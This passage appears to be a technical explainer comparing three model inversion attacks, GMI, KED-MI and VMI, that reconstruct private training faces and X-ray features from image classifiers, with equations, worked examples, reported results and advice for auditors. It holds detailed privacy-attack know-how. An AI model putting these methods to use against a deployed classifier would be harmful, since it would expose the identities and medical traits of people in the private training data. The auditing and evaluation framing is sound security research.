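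When the attacker has no photograph, the baseline almost inevitably scores 0%, because a random face has about a one in 1,000 chance of being assigned to the right person. This comparison shows that GMI is using the target classifier, but not whether it builds a new face or just finds a public face that resembles the victim. To test this, Chen and colleagues placed GMI's reconstructions next to the public photographs closest to the victim in the evaluation classifier's feature space. They concluded that GMI was not simply copying similar public faces, but they judged this by eye on a small number of examples.

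#### Keeping the target out of the baseline

A baseline measures public knowledge only if its generator was trained without the target classifier. Zhang and colleagues' baseline has identical scores for all three networks, which suggests that they trained it without using any of those networks. If an auditor uses GMI's generator and only removes the identity loss from the search, the generator may still contain some information from the target because of the diversity term used in its training.

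In *SecretGen*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of baseline on classifiers trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, giving the attacker masked photographs. One baseline used the target classifier's features in the diversity term, and the other used features from a face recogniser trained on public data. With the centre mask, the public version scored 22%. Using the target's features raised this to 42% for VGG16, 40% for ResNet-152 and 27% for face.evoLVe. The full GMI attack reached 57%, 56% and 60%.

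On VGG16, changing the features in the diversity term added 20 points, while searching for a code added only 15. The 20-point gain may reflect substantial leakage through the generator, or it may reflect differences in how the networks were trained. The public recogniser was trained on faces, while VGG16 and ResNet-152 began as general image classifiers. A diversity term based on a face recogniser's features may push the generator to vary identity more, which would make a random guess less likely to match the victim. The face.evoLVe comparison is fairer because that network was pretrained on the same large set of celebrity faces as the public recogniser. The gain there was only five points, so the leakage through the diversity term is probably small.

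### Two limits of the attack

The diversity term trains the generator to produce faces that the target classifier can tell apart, but it gives no information about which faces resemble the private people. GMI never uses the class probabilities that the classifier assigns to the public photographs, although the attacker could easily compute them. A public face with a high probability for Alice therefore influences the generator no more than any other. Chen and colleagues argue that these probabilities could help the generator learn the features that matter for the private classes, which is why KED-MI uses them.

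GMI also produces only one image per class, although the classifier learned Alice from about 27 photographs with different poses, expressions and lighting. The images from the four discarded starts don't reliably supply this variety, because nothing in the search makes them differ, and some may not look like her at all. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants another image has to run the whole search again. A set of 100 images of Alice, each chosen from five starts, would take 750,000 gradient steps. KED-MI and VMI avoid this repetition by fitting a distribution from which the attacker can draw as many images as needed.

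## How KED-MI trains its generator on the target's own labels

KED-MI keeps GMI's two stages but changes how the attacker trains the generator in the first and searches for latent codes in the second.

### Labelling the public photographs

The attacker runs every public photograph through the target classifier and records all $K$ probabilities, where $K$ is the number of private classes (1,000 in the face experiments). The people in these photographs are not among the private classes, but the probabilities must still sum to one. Chen and colleagues call this list of probabilities a soft label, as opposed to a hard label, which gives only the most likely class.

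A public face that the target classifier scores highly for a private person probably shares some of the features the classifier uses to recognise that person. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023), which presents a later attack that also labels public images with the target classifier, gives the example of a young white man with blond hair. The public photographs that score highest for him mostly show white people with blond hair.

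Labelling takes little computation, just one pass through the classifier per photograph. It needs no gradients, so an attacker who could only query the model for its full list of probabilities could do it too.

### A discriminator with K+1 outputs

GMI's discriminator gives each image a single score for realism, while KED-MI's is a classifier with $K+1$ outputs, one for each private person and one for "fake". If $q_k(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to output $k$ for image $x$, then the probability that the image is real is $D(x) = 1 - q_{K+1}(x)$.

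The design comes from *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016), which used it to train classifiers on a few images with true labels and many unlabelled ones. The KED-MI attacker has no true labels and uses the target's soft labels for the whole public set.

The discriminator's loss is the sum of two parts. With $p_k(x)$ for the target classifier's probability for person $k$, the supervised loss is

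$$L_{\text{sup}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,\log q_k(x),$$

where $x$ is a public photograph. It pushes the discriminator to give each photograph the same probabilities as the target classifier does. The unsupervised loss is the usual GAN loss, which pushes the discriminator to tell photographs from generated images:

$$L_{\text{unsup}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

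The two parts overlap slightly. Let $r_k(x)$ be the discriminator's probability for person $k$ given that the image is real, so that $q_k(x) = D(x)\,r_k(x)$. Because the soft labels sum to one,

$$-\sum_{k} p_k(x)\log q_k(x) = -\sum_{k} p_k(x)\log r_k(x) - \log D(x).$$

The supervised loss therefore also rewards the discriminator for recognising photographs as real. Salimans and colleagues avoid this double counting by using $r_k$ in the supervised loss.

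#### One photograph, two resemblances

Suppose the public data includes a photograph of Carol, and the target classifier assigns it probabilities of 0.6 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.1 spread evenly over the other 998 people. An untrained discriminator gives all 1,000 people the same probability, so each $r_k$ is 0.001 and the sum over $r_k$ above is 6.9. The sum is lowest, at about 1.6, when the discriminator reproduces the soft label exactly.

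The gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw score for person $k$, before the scores become probabilities, is $r_k - p_k$. At the start this is −0.599 for Alice, −0.299 for Bob and +0.0009 for each of the others. The update raises Alice's score about twice as much as Bob's and lowers everyone else's very slightly. If the discriminator later overshoots and gives Alice a probability of 0.8, her gradient becomes positive and the update lowers her score.

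A hard label would push Alice's probability towards 1 and discard the resemblance to Bob. To match the target classifier's probabilities for both people, the discriminator has to detect the features in Carol's photograph that the classifier associates with each of them, perhaps eyebrows like Alice's and a jaw like Bob's. A person might not notice these features. If the target classifier gave Alice 0.6 because of the lighting, the discriminator would learn to use the lighting too.

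### What the generator learns from the discriminator

KED-MI's generator minimises

$$L_G = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[f(G(z))] \big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_h L_{\text{entropy}},$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of signals in one of the discriminator's middle layers.

The first term, feature matching, also comes from Salimans and colleagues. It pushes the generator to make each feature as strong, on average, in generated images as in public photographs. If a feature averages 0.4 on the photographs and 0.1 on generated faces, it adds 0.09 to the loss, and the generator shifts towards images that trigger the feature more. The discriminator predicts the soft labels from its middle layer, so that layer should contain many of the features that the target classifier uses to tell the private people apart. In GMI, training encourages the discriminator to keep such a feature only if it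 also helps to separate photographs from fakes.

In Salimans and colleagues' 2016 experiments, adding class labels made the generated images look better to human raters. They suggest that classifying objects makes the discriminator rely on the features that people attend to. KED-MI uses the same effect to make its discriminator rely on the target classifier's features instead. Feature matching trained good classifiers in the 2016 experiments, but the digits it generated were easy to tell from real ones.

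Feature matching only sets averages over the whole public set, and the public set is full of faces like Carol's that fall between private people. The entropy term is there to move the generator away from them:

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = -\mathbb{E}_{z}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(G(z))\,\log q_k(G(z)).$$

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many people and low when it falls on one. If the discriminator is sure an image is real, the entropy is 6.9 for an even spread over 1,000 people, 1.6 for Carol's soft label, and about 0.5 for a face with a probability of 0.95 for Alice. Chen and colleagues reason that the target classifier is confident about the photographs it was trained on, so a generator whose faces also get confident predictions should be closer to the private data. The entropy term doesn't depend on which person gets the high probability, and its weight, $\lambda_h$, is only 0.0001.

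The pixel search weakens this reasoning because it showed that a classifier can make a confident prediction on an image that isn't a face. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, argue that the entropy term conflicts with the goal of realistic images and leads the generator to produce artifacts instead of private features. They cite evidence that KED-MI does worse than conventional training when the attacker uses StyleGAN, a larger generator for high-resolution images.

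Chen and colleagues found no such damage in their own test, which used a much smaller generator. Adding the entropy term improved FID slightly, from 33.8 to 31.1. But they computed FID only on reconstructions that the evaluation classifier recognised as the right person, so an image ruined by artifacts would usually not have affected the score.

### Fitting a distribution of codes to each person

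In the second stage, both networks stay fixed and the attacker learns a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for the chosen person $y$. Each latent code is then

$$z = \sigma\epsilon + \mu, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The search begins with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the distribution from which the generator received its codes in training, so the first samples are ordinary random faces. Over 1,500 steps the attacker adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to minimise $L_{\text{prior}} + \lambda_i L_{\text{id}}$, with $\lambda_i = 100$ as in GMI. Both losses are averages over $n$ draws of the noise:

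$$L_{\text{prior}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\log D\big(G(\sigma\epsilon_l+\mu)\big), \qquad L_{\text{id}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\log p_y\big(G(\sigma\epsilon_l+\mu)\big).$$

Writing the code as $\sigma\epsilon + \mu$ is called the reparameterisation trick. Gradient descent cannot adjust a random draw, but it can adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ here because all the randomness is in $\epsilon$, which is multiplied by $\sigma$ and added to $\mu$. Suppose the code is a single number $z$ and the loss is $(z-2)^2$. With $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and noise draws of 1 and −1, the codes are 1 and −1, and the loss has slopes of −2 and −6 at those points. The gradient for $\mu$ is the average slope, −4, so $\mu$ increases towards 2. The gradient for $\sigma$ is the average of each slope times its noise, +2, so $\sigma$ decreases.

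One equation in the KED-MI paper defines the identity loss without the logarithm. The sampled version a few lines later includes it, and so does *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) when it restates the attack. The difference affects implementations most at the start of the search. The slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so at a target probability of 0.001 the gradient is 1,000 times stronger with the logarithm than without it.

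The published attack also simplifies an earlier version from *Improved Techniques for Model Inversion Attack* (Chen, Jia and Qi, 2020), which multiplied the noise by a full matrix so that the numbers in the code could vary together. For a code of 100 numbers, that matrix has 10,000 entries to learn. The published paper leaves this richer distribution to future work.

Chen and colleagues show samples from the fitted distributions in which the same person appears with different poses, expressions, hair and beards. However, no term in the loss rewards a wide spread, and the Gaussian may shrink towards a single face.

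### Results against GMI

Chen and colleagues ran both attacks on the same three CelebA classifiers. For KED-MI they drew five images per person from the fitted distribution, and for GMI they ran five searches from random starts. They averaged the scores in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the published code. The table gives attack accuracy.

| Target classifier | GMI, Chen and colleagues | KED-MI, Chen and colleagues | GMI, Nguyen and colleagues | KED-MI, Nguyen and colleagues |
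|---|---|---|---|---|
| face.evoLVe | 31% | 81% | 27% | 81% |
| ResNet-152 | 32% | 81% | 31% | 81% |
| VGG16 | 21% | 72% | 19% | 74% |

The averaging puts GMI at a disadvantage, but KED-MI's lead is too large for that to explain. KED-MI is at least 35 points ahead on every network even when compared with the 28% to 46% that Zhang and colleagues reported for GMI.

KED-MI's failures are also closer to the right person than GMI's. The evaluation classifier's top five answers included the right person for 92% to 96% of KED-MI's reconstructions, compared with 43% to 57% for GMI. KED-MI recovered some general attributes better too. A separate attribute classifier found the correct sex in 94% of its reconstructions, versus 86% for GMI, and was correct about whether the person wore lipstick in 74%, versus 57%. Accuracy hardly differed for blond hair and glasses. GMI was already at 95% for glasses,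 probably because most people in the photographs wear none.

On the other datasets, attack accuracy rose from 8% to 68% for handwritten digits, from 21% to 47% for chest X-rays and from 56% to 96% for CIFAR-10. On the digits, GMI had produced 6s in place of 0s, but KED-MI produced recognisable 0s from the same public data.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the new generator training, which keeps the features of public images that are likely to appear in private ones. That may be right, but the soft labels alone don't obviously select those features, because the target classifier labels many public 6s as 0. The comparison changes both the generator and the search, so the fitted distribution could account for part of the gain.

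### Which change does the work

For faces, Chen and colleagues separated the effects of these changes by attacking the CelebA VGG16 with different combinations of soft labels, the entropy term and the fitted distribution. They did not test the entropy term without soft labels, because an ordinary discriminator doesn't output the class probabilities needed to compute it.

| Version of the attack | Attack accuracy | FID (lower is better) |
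|---|---|---|
| GMI | 21% | 52.5 |
| Soft labels | 35% | 33.8 |
| Soft labels and entropy | 43% | 31.1 |
| Fitted distribution | 47% | 45.3 |
| Soft labels and fitted distribution | 62% | 23.8 |
| All three | 72% | 23.7 |

The fitted distribution gives the largest single improvement. It adds 26 points to plain GMI, 27 when the attack already uses soft labels, and 29 when it also uses the entropy term. Soft labels add 14 or 15 points, and the entropy term adds another 8 to 10. These gains are nearly independent, so about half of KED-MI's lead over GMI comes from the search and half from the generator.

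The ranking is different for FID, which soft labels alone lower by 19 points and the fitted distribution alone by only 7. So the labels seem to do more to improve the quality of the successful images, while the distribution does more to increase their number.

Using a distribution helps a surprising amount, given that the score only measures whether each image shows the right person. One likely reason is that a search for a single code can settle on an isolated point where the target classifier happens to be confident. A Gaussian with some width must score well at neighbouring codes too, so the search is less likely to settle on such a point. But unlike GMI, KED-MI also starts from the centre of the latent space and adds noise to the code, and either change might help the search avoid a poor result even if the final spread were tiny. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but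 an auditor could do so by starting GMI's search at $z = 0$, with and without noise.

### Does the generator only return public faces?

One objection to using soft labels is that the attack could count as a success without building a new face from what the target classifier learned about Alice. The public set contains 30,000 photographs, and some of the people in them will look like her. If the generator had memorised those photographs, the search could return the closest lookalike. An evaluation classifier trained only on the private people would have to assign the lookalike to one of them, and might well choose Alice.

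Chen and colleagues checked whether the two attacks were just repeating similar public images. For each private photograph of a person under attack, they found the nearest public photograph, measuring distance in the evaluation classifier's feature space, which reflects visual resemblance better than pixel distance does. They then displayed both photographs alongside the two attacks' reconstructions. The reconstructions differed from the public photographs, and Chen and colleagues concluded that both attacks create new images.

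The check makes it unlikely that the attacks return the public face closest to Alice. They could still return a copy of some other public face, because the check uses only the public photographs nearest to the private ones. To find a copy, the auditor has to search for the public photographs nearest to the reconstruction, and should do this for every reconstruction instead of judging a few by eye.

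The handwritten digits are better evidence against copying. The public set contained no 0 to copy, and the evaluation classifier for that test covered all ten digits, so it could have labeled a copied 6 as a 6. KED-MI still reached 68%. This result may not hold for faces, since a set of 30,000 photographs is far more likely to contain a good lookalike.

An auditor can measure how much of KED-MI's success could come from copying public photographs of lookalikes. The target classifier has already scored every public photograph, so the auditor can pick the one with the highest probability for Alice, do the same for the other 999 people, and run the evaluation classifier on these 1,000 photographs as if they were reconstructions. Chen and colleagues do not report this baseline. If its accuracy were 10%, copying could explain little of KED-MI's 72% to 81%, but if it were 60%, choosing public photographs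 would be enough to achieve most of that accuracy.

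## How VMI fits a distribution of images to each class

Variational model inversion (VMI) tries to approximate the whole distribution $p(x \mid y)$ of photographs $x$ that could show a chosen person $y$, in any pose, expression or lighting. Wang and colleagues define a perfect attack as one that produces this distribution, and they note that this goal differs slightly from recovering the training photographs themselves.

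"Variational Model Inversion Attacks" gives two reasons why an attacker might want the whole range of images in a class. A face-recognition lock may check a sequence of images, so a single picture of the victim would not be enough to fool it. In federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, a malicious insider may want to know how much another organisation's data vary within each class.

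### Comparing two distributions

VMI uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the attack's distribution of images, $q$, is from the true one, $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\log q(x) - \log p(x)\big].$$

Suppose Alice smiles in half of her possible photographs. If she smiles in 90% of the attack's images, the divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. If she smiles in all of them, it is 0.69. But if even a few of the attack's images could not be Alice, $p(x)$ is zero for those images and the divergence is infinite.

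The order of the two distributions determines which errors are penalised most. Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues averages over true images, so it heavily penalises an attack that misses part of their range. VMI instead averages over the attack's own images, which penalises wrong images heavily and missing ones fairly lightly. An attack can therefore do quite well on VMI's objective while showing only some of the ways Alice can look.

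The attacker has no formula for $p(x \mid y)$ and no photographs of Alice to estimate it from. Variational inference turns approximating this distribution into an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a family of distributions that are easy to sample from, such as Gaussians with an adjustable mean and spread, and looks for the member with the smallest divergence from $p(x \mid y)$.

### From images to latent codes

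Bayes' rule gives $p(x \mid y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)/p(y)$. Substituting this into the divergence splits it into three parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(x) \,\|\, p(x \mid y)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q(x)}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(x) \,\|\, p(x)\big) + \log p(y).$$

The first part is the likelihood term, which is low when the attack's images look like the chosen person. The second is the prior term, which is low when those images are distributed like the private photographs in general. The third doesn't depend on $q$, so the attacker can ignore it.

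The prior term is a problem because the attacker doesn't know $p(x)$, the distribution of the private photographs. Wang and colleagues therefore make the common-generator assumption, which is that a generator trained on public images can also produce the private ones, though perhaps with different frequencies. For example, if people in the private photographs wear make-up more often than those in the public ones, latent codes for faces with make-up are more common in the private data, but the same generator can still produce those faces. $p_{\text{priv}}(z)$ denotes the unknown distribution of codes that would reproduce the private photographs.

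The attack can now fit a distribution of codes, $q(z)$, instead of a distribution of images. The divergence between the images is never larger than the divergence between the codes:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p_{\text{priv}}(z)\big) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(x) \,\|\, p(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(x)}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{priv}}(z \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

This holds because the same generator turns codes into images for both distributions, so it adds no divergence. The last term compares the codes that could have produced a given image. It cannot be negative, so replacing the image divergence with the code divergence gives an upper bound on the original objective, and the attacker minimises this bound. If every code produces a different image, the last term is zero and the two divergences are equal.

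Two unknowns remain. The attacker replaces $p_{\text{priv}}(z)$ with $p(z)$, the standard normal distribution from which the generator received its codes in training. The attacker also replaces the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ with the target classifier's output, $p_y$. Neither replacement is exact, so VMI adds a weight, $\gamma$, to the prior term:

$$L_\gamma(q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[-\log p_y(G(z))\big] + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

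The first term is the identity loss, averaged over the fitted distribution. The second serves the same purpose as the prior loss, but it depends only on the codes and doesn't use a discriminator.

### What γ controls

If $q$ could take any shape, the distribution that minimises this objective would be

$$q_\gamma(z) \propto p(z)\; p_y(G(z))^{1/\gamma}.$$

Statisticians call $q_\gamma$ a power posterior because it raises the likelihood to a power before applying Bayes' rule. It minimizes $L_\gamma$ because the divergence from $q$ to $q_\gamma$ equals $L_\gamma(q)/\gamma$ plus a constant, and that divergence is smallest at $q = q_\gamma$.

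At $\gamma = 1$, this distribution is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. An attacker could also sample from it by generating random faces and keeping each one with a probability equal to the target classifier's probability for Alice. If that probability averaged 0.001, the attacker would need to generate about 1,000 faces for each one kept.

Lowering $\gamma$ makes the attack follow the classifier more closely. Suppose the generator produces two faces equally often, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for Alice. At $\gamma = 1$, the first face is three times as common as the second in the attack's output. At $\gamma = 0.1$ it is about 59,000 times as common, and at $\gamma = 10$ it is only 1.1 times as common. At $\gamma = 0$ the distribution shrinks to the single code with the highest probability for Alice. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the classifier stops affecting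 the output and the attack produces random faces.

The one-number example used for KED-MI, in which the loss is $(z-2)^2$, shows how the spread changes. With VMI's prior term added, the best distribution has mean $4/(2+\gamma)$ and variance $\gamma/(2+\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 1$ the mean is 1.33 and the standard deviation is 0.58. At $\gamma = 0.1$ they are 1.90 and 0.22. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence from the standard normal is

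$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\big),$$

which grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Any positive $\gamma$ therefore stops the distribution from collapsing to a point, a safeguard that KED-MI lacks.

#### Does miscalibration justify the values used?

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose the target classifier gives Alice a probability of 0.99 on a group of faces, but only 70% of them are hers. The Bayesian posterior, at $\gamma = 1$, would give these faces too much weight. Raising $\gamma$ above 1 reduces the influence of an overconfident classifier, and lowering it below 1 increases the influence of an underconfident one. Wang and colleagues use this to justify making $\gamma$ adjustable. They also argue that the public codes may not represent the private ones well, in which case a lower $\gamma$ gives the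 prior less weight.

The CelebA comparison tested values of 0, 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.001, the attack raises the classifier's probability to the 1,000th power. Correcting for an overconfident classifier would require a power below 1, so miscalibration is a weak justification for these values unless the classifier was severely underconfident. A poor prior explains them better, and small values also gave much higher attack accuracy.

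### Flows and one code per layer

The simplest choice for $q(z)$ is a Gaussian, but the codes that produce Alice may not form a single cluster. Codes for her face with glasses might lie in one region and codes for her face without them in another. Wang and colleagues therefore also use a normalizing flow, a network that turns Gaussian noise into a more complicated distribution through a series of reversible steps.

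Each step of VMI's flow splits a list of numbers into two halves. It leaves the first half unchanged and adds to the second half an amount that a small network computes from the first. If the numbers are 1 and 3, and the small network returns 2 for an input of 1, the result is 1 and 5. Subtracting 2 undoes the step. The flow shuffles the numbers between steps so that all of them change, and the full model has 30 such blocks. Because every step is reversible, the attacker can compute the density $q(z)$ of any code the flow produces, as the KL term requires.

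The attack also gains flexibility from StyleGAN, a generator with two parts. A mapping network $f$ turns the code $z$ into a second list of numbers, $w$, and a synthesis network $S$ builds the image from $w$ in layers. In ordinary use every layer receives the same $w$. VMI gives each layer its own code instead, with its own flow or Gaussian. With $L$ layers, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y\big(S(f(z_1), \dots, f(z_L))\big)\big] + \frac{\gamma}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_l(z_l) \,\|\, p(z_l)\big).$$

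The CelebA generator has ten layers. Wang and colleagues mixed codes from different faces and found that layers 0 to 2 control hairstyle and the outline of the face, and layers 3 to 6 control the eyes, nose, mouth and hair colour. Layers 7 to 9 affect lighting and shading but not identity.

After the attack, the distributions for the early layers had generally moved furthest from the prior and had the least spread. This is because changing the code for a lighting layer increases the KL term in the objective but hardly raises the probability for Alice, so the attack mostly leaves that layer unchanged. The resulting images have similar facial features under varied lighting.

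The sum's weakness is that it scores each layer's code separately. The generator learned to make faces with the same code in every layer, so codes that are ordinary individually could together produce an odd face without raising the prior term.

### Results on CelebA

Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 trained on the 1,000 people with the most photographs in CelebA, using the rest of CelebA as public data. The classifier reached 69% accuracy on validation photographs. Their published script runs the attack on the first 100 of those 1,000 people. The evaluation classifier, a face recogniser pretrained on a large collection of faces and then adapted to the same 1,000 people, correctly identified the person in 97% of unseen photographs.

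The VMI experiments used two generators, StyleGAN and the simpler DCGAN. The diversity score in the table averages recall and coverage, which both measure how much of the variety in a person's real photographs also appears in the reconstructions.

| Attack | Distribution of codes | γ | Attack accuracy | Diversity (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Single code | – | 7% | 0.52 | 43.2 |
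| VMI, DCGAN | Gaussian | 0 | 24% | 0.41 | 29.0 |
| VMI, DCGAN | Flow | 0 | 33% | 0.19 | 58.4 |
| VMI, DCGAN | Flow | 0.001 | 37% | 0.34 | 40.9 |
| VMI, DCGAN | Flow | 0.1 | 13% | 0.41 | 40.7 |
| VMI, StyleGAN | Gaussian | 0 | 57% | 0.60 | 16.7 |
| VMI, StyleGAN | Gaussian | 0.001 | 56% | 0.61 | 16.1 |
| VMI, StyleGAN | Gaussian | 0.1 | 23% | 0.70 | 13.5 |
| VMI, StyleGAN | Flow | 0 | 58% | 0.54 | 17.3 |
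| VMI, StyleGAN | Flow | 0.001 | 55% | 0.56 | 17.4 |
| VMI, StyleGAN | Flow | 0.1 | 39% | 0.59 | 21.4 |

Nguyen and colleagues later ran the StyleGAN and flow version of VMI with the official code and the same kind of target classifier. They got 60% attack accuracy and an FID of 16.8, which supports the main result.

#### How much comes from the objective

With DCGAN as the generator, attack accuracy rises from 7% for GMI to 37% for the best version of VMI. Of those 30 percentage points, 17 come from fitting a Gaussian with $\gamma = 0$, which switches off the prior term. The flow adds nine points and the prior term adds four. These last two gains are small compared with the margins of error of five to nine points.

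The 7% baseline is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of GMI because no code was available, and they acknowledge that their score differs from the original. When Nguyen and colleagues reran GMI on CelebA, it scored at least 19%. They attacked different classifiers, so this doesn't prove that the 7% is too low, but a stronger baseline could remove much of the apparent gain from fitting a distribution.

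Switching from DCGAN to StyleGAN adds 18 to 33 points when the distribution and $\gamma$ stay the same. Some of this gain may come from the separate codes for each layer, which only the StyleGAN version has. The table does not show how much comes from these codes and how much from the quality of the generator.

The improvement in realism comes mostly from the generator. At $\gamma = 0.001$ with a flow, switching from DCGAN to StyleGAN lowers FID from 40.9 to 17.4, while the difference between GMI and VMI on DCGAN is only about two points. Wang and colleagues measured FIDs of 31.3 for DCGAN and 19.2 for StyleGAN before any attack. In Qiu and colleagues' benchmark at 64 by 64 pixels, PPA had the lowest FID of the white-box attacks but not the highest accuracy. They attribute the low FID to PPA's StyleGAN2 generator.

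#### The trade-off between accuracy and diversity

Raising $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers accuracy and increases diversity, as expected, but the gain in diversity is small for the accuracy lost. With StyleGAN and a Gaussian, accuracy falls by 33 points while diversity rises from 0.61 to 0.70. With a flow, accuracy falls by 16 points, diversity barely changes and FID gets worse.

The predicted collapse at $\gamma = 0$ appears only with DCGAN and a flow, where diversity drops to 0.19 and recall to zero. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.001 in that setup restores some variety without reducing accuracy. With StyleGAN and a Gaussian, diversity is already 0.60 at $\gamma = 0$, even though the objective does not reward spread. This is probably because the theory describes the exact optimum and the search stopped well before reaching it.

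The diversity score is also a poor measure of whether images show the right person. GMI scores 0.52, higher than any DCGAN version of VMI, although the evaluation classifier recognises the right person in only 7% of its images. The score uses features from a general-purpose image network, so varied pictures of the wrong people can still score highly. An auditor should choose $\gamma$ by accuracy first, and use diversity only to compare settings with similar accuracy.

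### Other target classifiers and chest X-rays

Wang and colleagues repeated the CelebA attack on two more classifiers. One was a VGG network trained from scratch. The other used ArcFace, a face recogniser pretrained on a large collection of datasets, and assigned each photograph to the private person nearest to it in ArcFace's feature space. They also attacked a ResNet-34 that sorts chest X-rays into eight diseases. The table gives attack accuracy.

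| Target classifier (accuracy on real images) | GMI | VMI, DCGAN, Gaussian | VMI, DCGAN, flow | VMI, StyleGAN, Gaussian | VMI, StyleGAN, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, faces (62%) | 4% | 16% | 12% | 17% | 33% |
| ArcFace, faces (96%) | 21% | 63% | 55% | 52% | 90% |
| ResNet-34, X-rays (45%) | 28% | 36% | 42% | 54% | 69% |

The full version of VMI, with StyleGAN and a flow, is the most accurate in every row. StyleGAN helps less consistently than on the first classifier. With a Gaussian, it raises accuracy by one point on VGG and lowers it by 11 on ArcFace. VMI's margins of error on the two face classifiers are mostly between 7 and 18 points, partly because these tests seem to cover only 20 people, so differences of this size mean little.

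The 90% on ArcFace fits the pattern that more accurate classifiers leak more, but it may be inflated. Wang and colleagues took the pretrained ArcFace model and the starting point for their evaluation classifier from the same public code repository. If the two networks share weights or training data, the evaluation classifier is likely to make some of the same mistakes as the target, and it could accept images that an independent classifier would reject.

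The X-ray results are harder to interpret because the evaluation classifier was right about only 50% of real X-rays, yet it assigned 69% of the full attack's reconstructions to the intended disease. The attack may be producing exaggerated signs of each disease that are easier to classify than real cases. The reconstructions had an FID of 123, compared with 57 for the untouched generator, and a diversity of 0.09. The Gaussian version was less accurate, at 54%, but had an FID of 64 and a diversity of 0.38. It is probably more informative for an auditor who wants to know what the classifier reveals about how a disease looks.

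VMI was also tested on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the public data. It reached 95% and GMI reached 92%, so this test hardly distinguishes the two attacks.

### When the common-generator assumption fails

VMI depends on the generator being able to produce images like the private ones. Wang and colleagues say it usually can. This condition is easy to meet in their CelebA test, because the public and private photographs come from the same dataset. Their X-ray test is less favourable because most of the public X-rays show healthy people, so the generator may have been trained on few examples of some of the diseases it has to reproduce.

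Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) independently tested VMI with mismatched data in *Plug & Play Attacks*, the paper that introduced PPA. They ran the Gaussian version of VMI against a FaceScrub classifier, using a StyleGAN2 generator trained on FFHQ portraits. The generator's images closely matched FFHQ (FID 3.6), but FFHQ differs much more from FaceScrub (FID 78) than CelebA does (FID 22).

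VMI still reached 62% attack accuracy despite the mismatch, slightly more than in the original CelebA test, but its other scores were far worse. Precision, the share of reconstructions that fall close to the person's real photographs in feature space, was 2.5%, compared with 88% in the original test with a Gaussian and $\gamma = 0.001$. Coverage, the share of real photographs with a reconstruction close by, fell from 98% to 4.5%. Struppek and colleagues report that the older attacks, including VMI, mostly failed to produce realistic images and seemed to focus on a few features such as glasses or beards.

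High attack accuracy with very low precision and coverage is therefore a warning sign, but not proof, that the assumption has failed, because precision and coverage also drop when the images differ only in style. For example, FFHQ portraits show the whole head and some background, while FaceScrub pictures show mostly the face. Struppek and colleagues point out that a reconstruction in the wrong style could still reveal who someone is.

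A poor search can also lower the scores. PPA used the same generator against the same classifier and reached 88% attack accuracy, 28% precision and 21% coverage. The generator could therefore produce much closer matches than VMI found, so the mismatch explains only part of VMI's poor scores.

An auditor who works for the model's owner can test the assumption directly, because they have the private photographs. For each photograph in a sample, the auditor searches for the latent code whose image is closest to it, without using the target classifier, then repeats the search for public photographs that were not used to train the generator. If the generator reproduces the public photographs well but the private ones badly, no search over its codes can recover the private faces accurately, and the auditor needs better-matched public data before drawing conclusions from a low score.

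## How the three attacks differ and which to run

One formula covers the searches of GMI, KED-MI and VMI. Each attack looks for the distribution of latent codes $q(z)$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[L_{\text{prior}}(z) + \lambda_i L_{\text{id}}(z)\big] - \beta H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, which grows as the codes spread out. Wang and colleagues observe that VMI's objective contains the older attacks as special cases. Dividing that objective by $\gamma$ gives this formula with $\beta = 1$, $\lambda_i = 1/\gamma$ and $L_{\text{prior}}(z) = -\log p(z)$. GMI and KED-MI have $\beta = 0$, and GMI puts all of $q$ on a single code. The 2015 pixel search fits too, if the code is the image itself and the prior loss is zero.

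| | GMI | KED-MI | VMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the generator learns from the target | To vary the features that the target uses | The target's probabilities for the public images | Nothing |
| What the search adjusts | One code | A Gaussian | A Gaussian or a flow, one per layer with StyleGAN |
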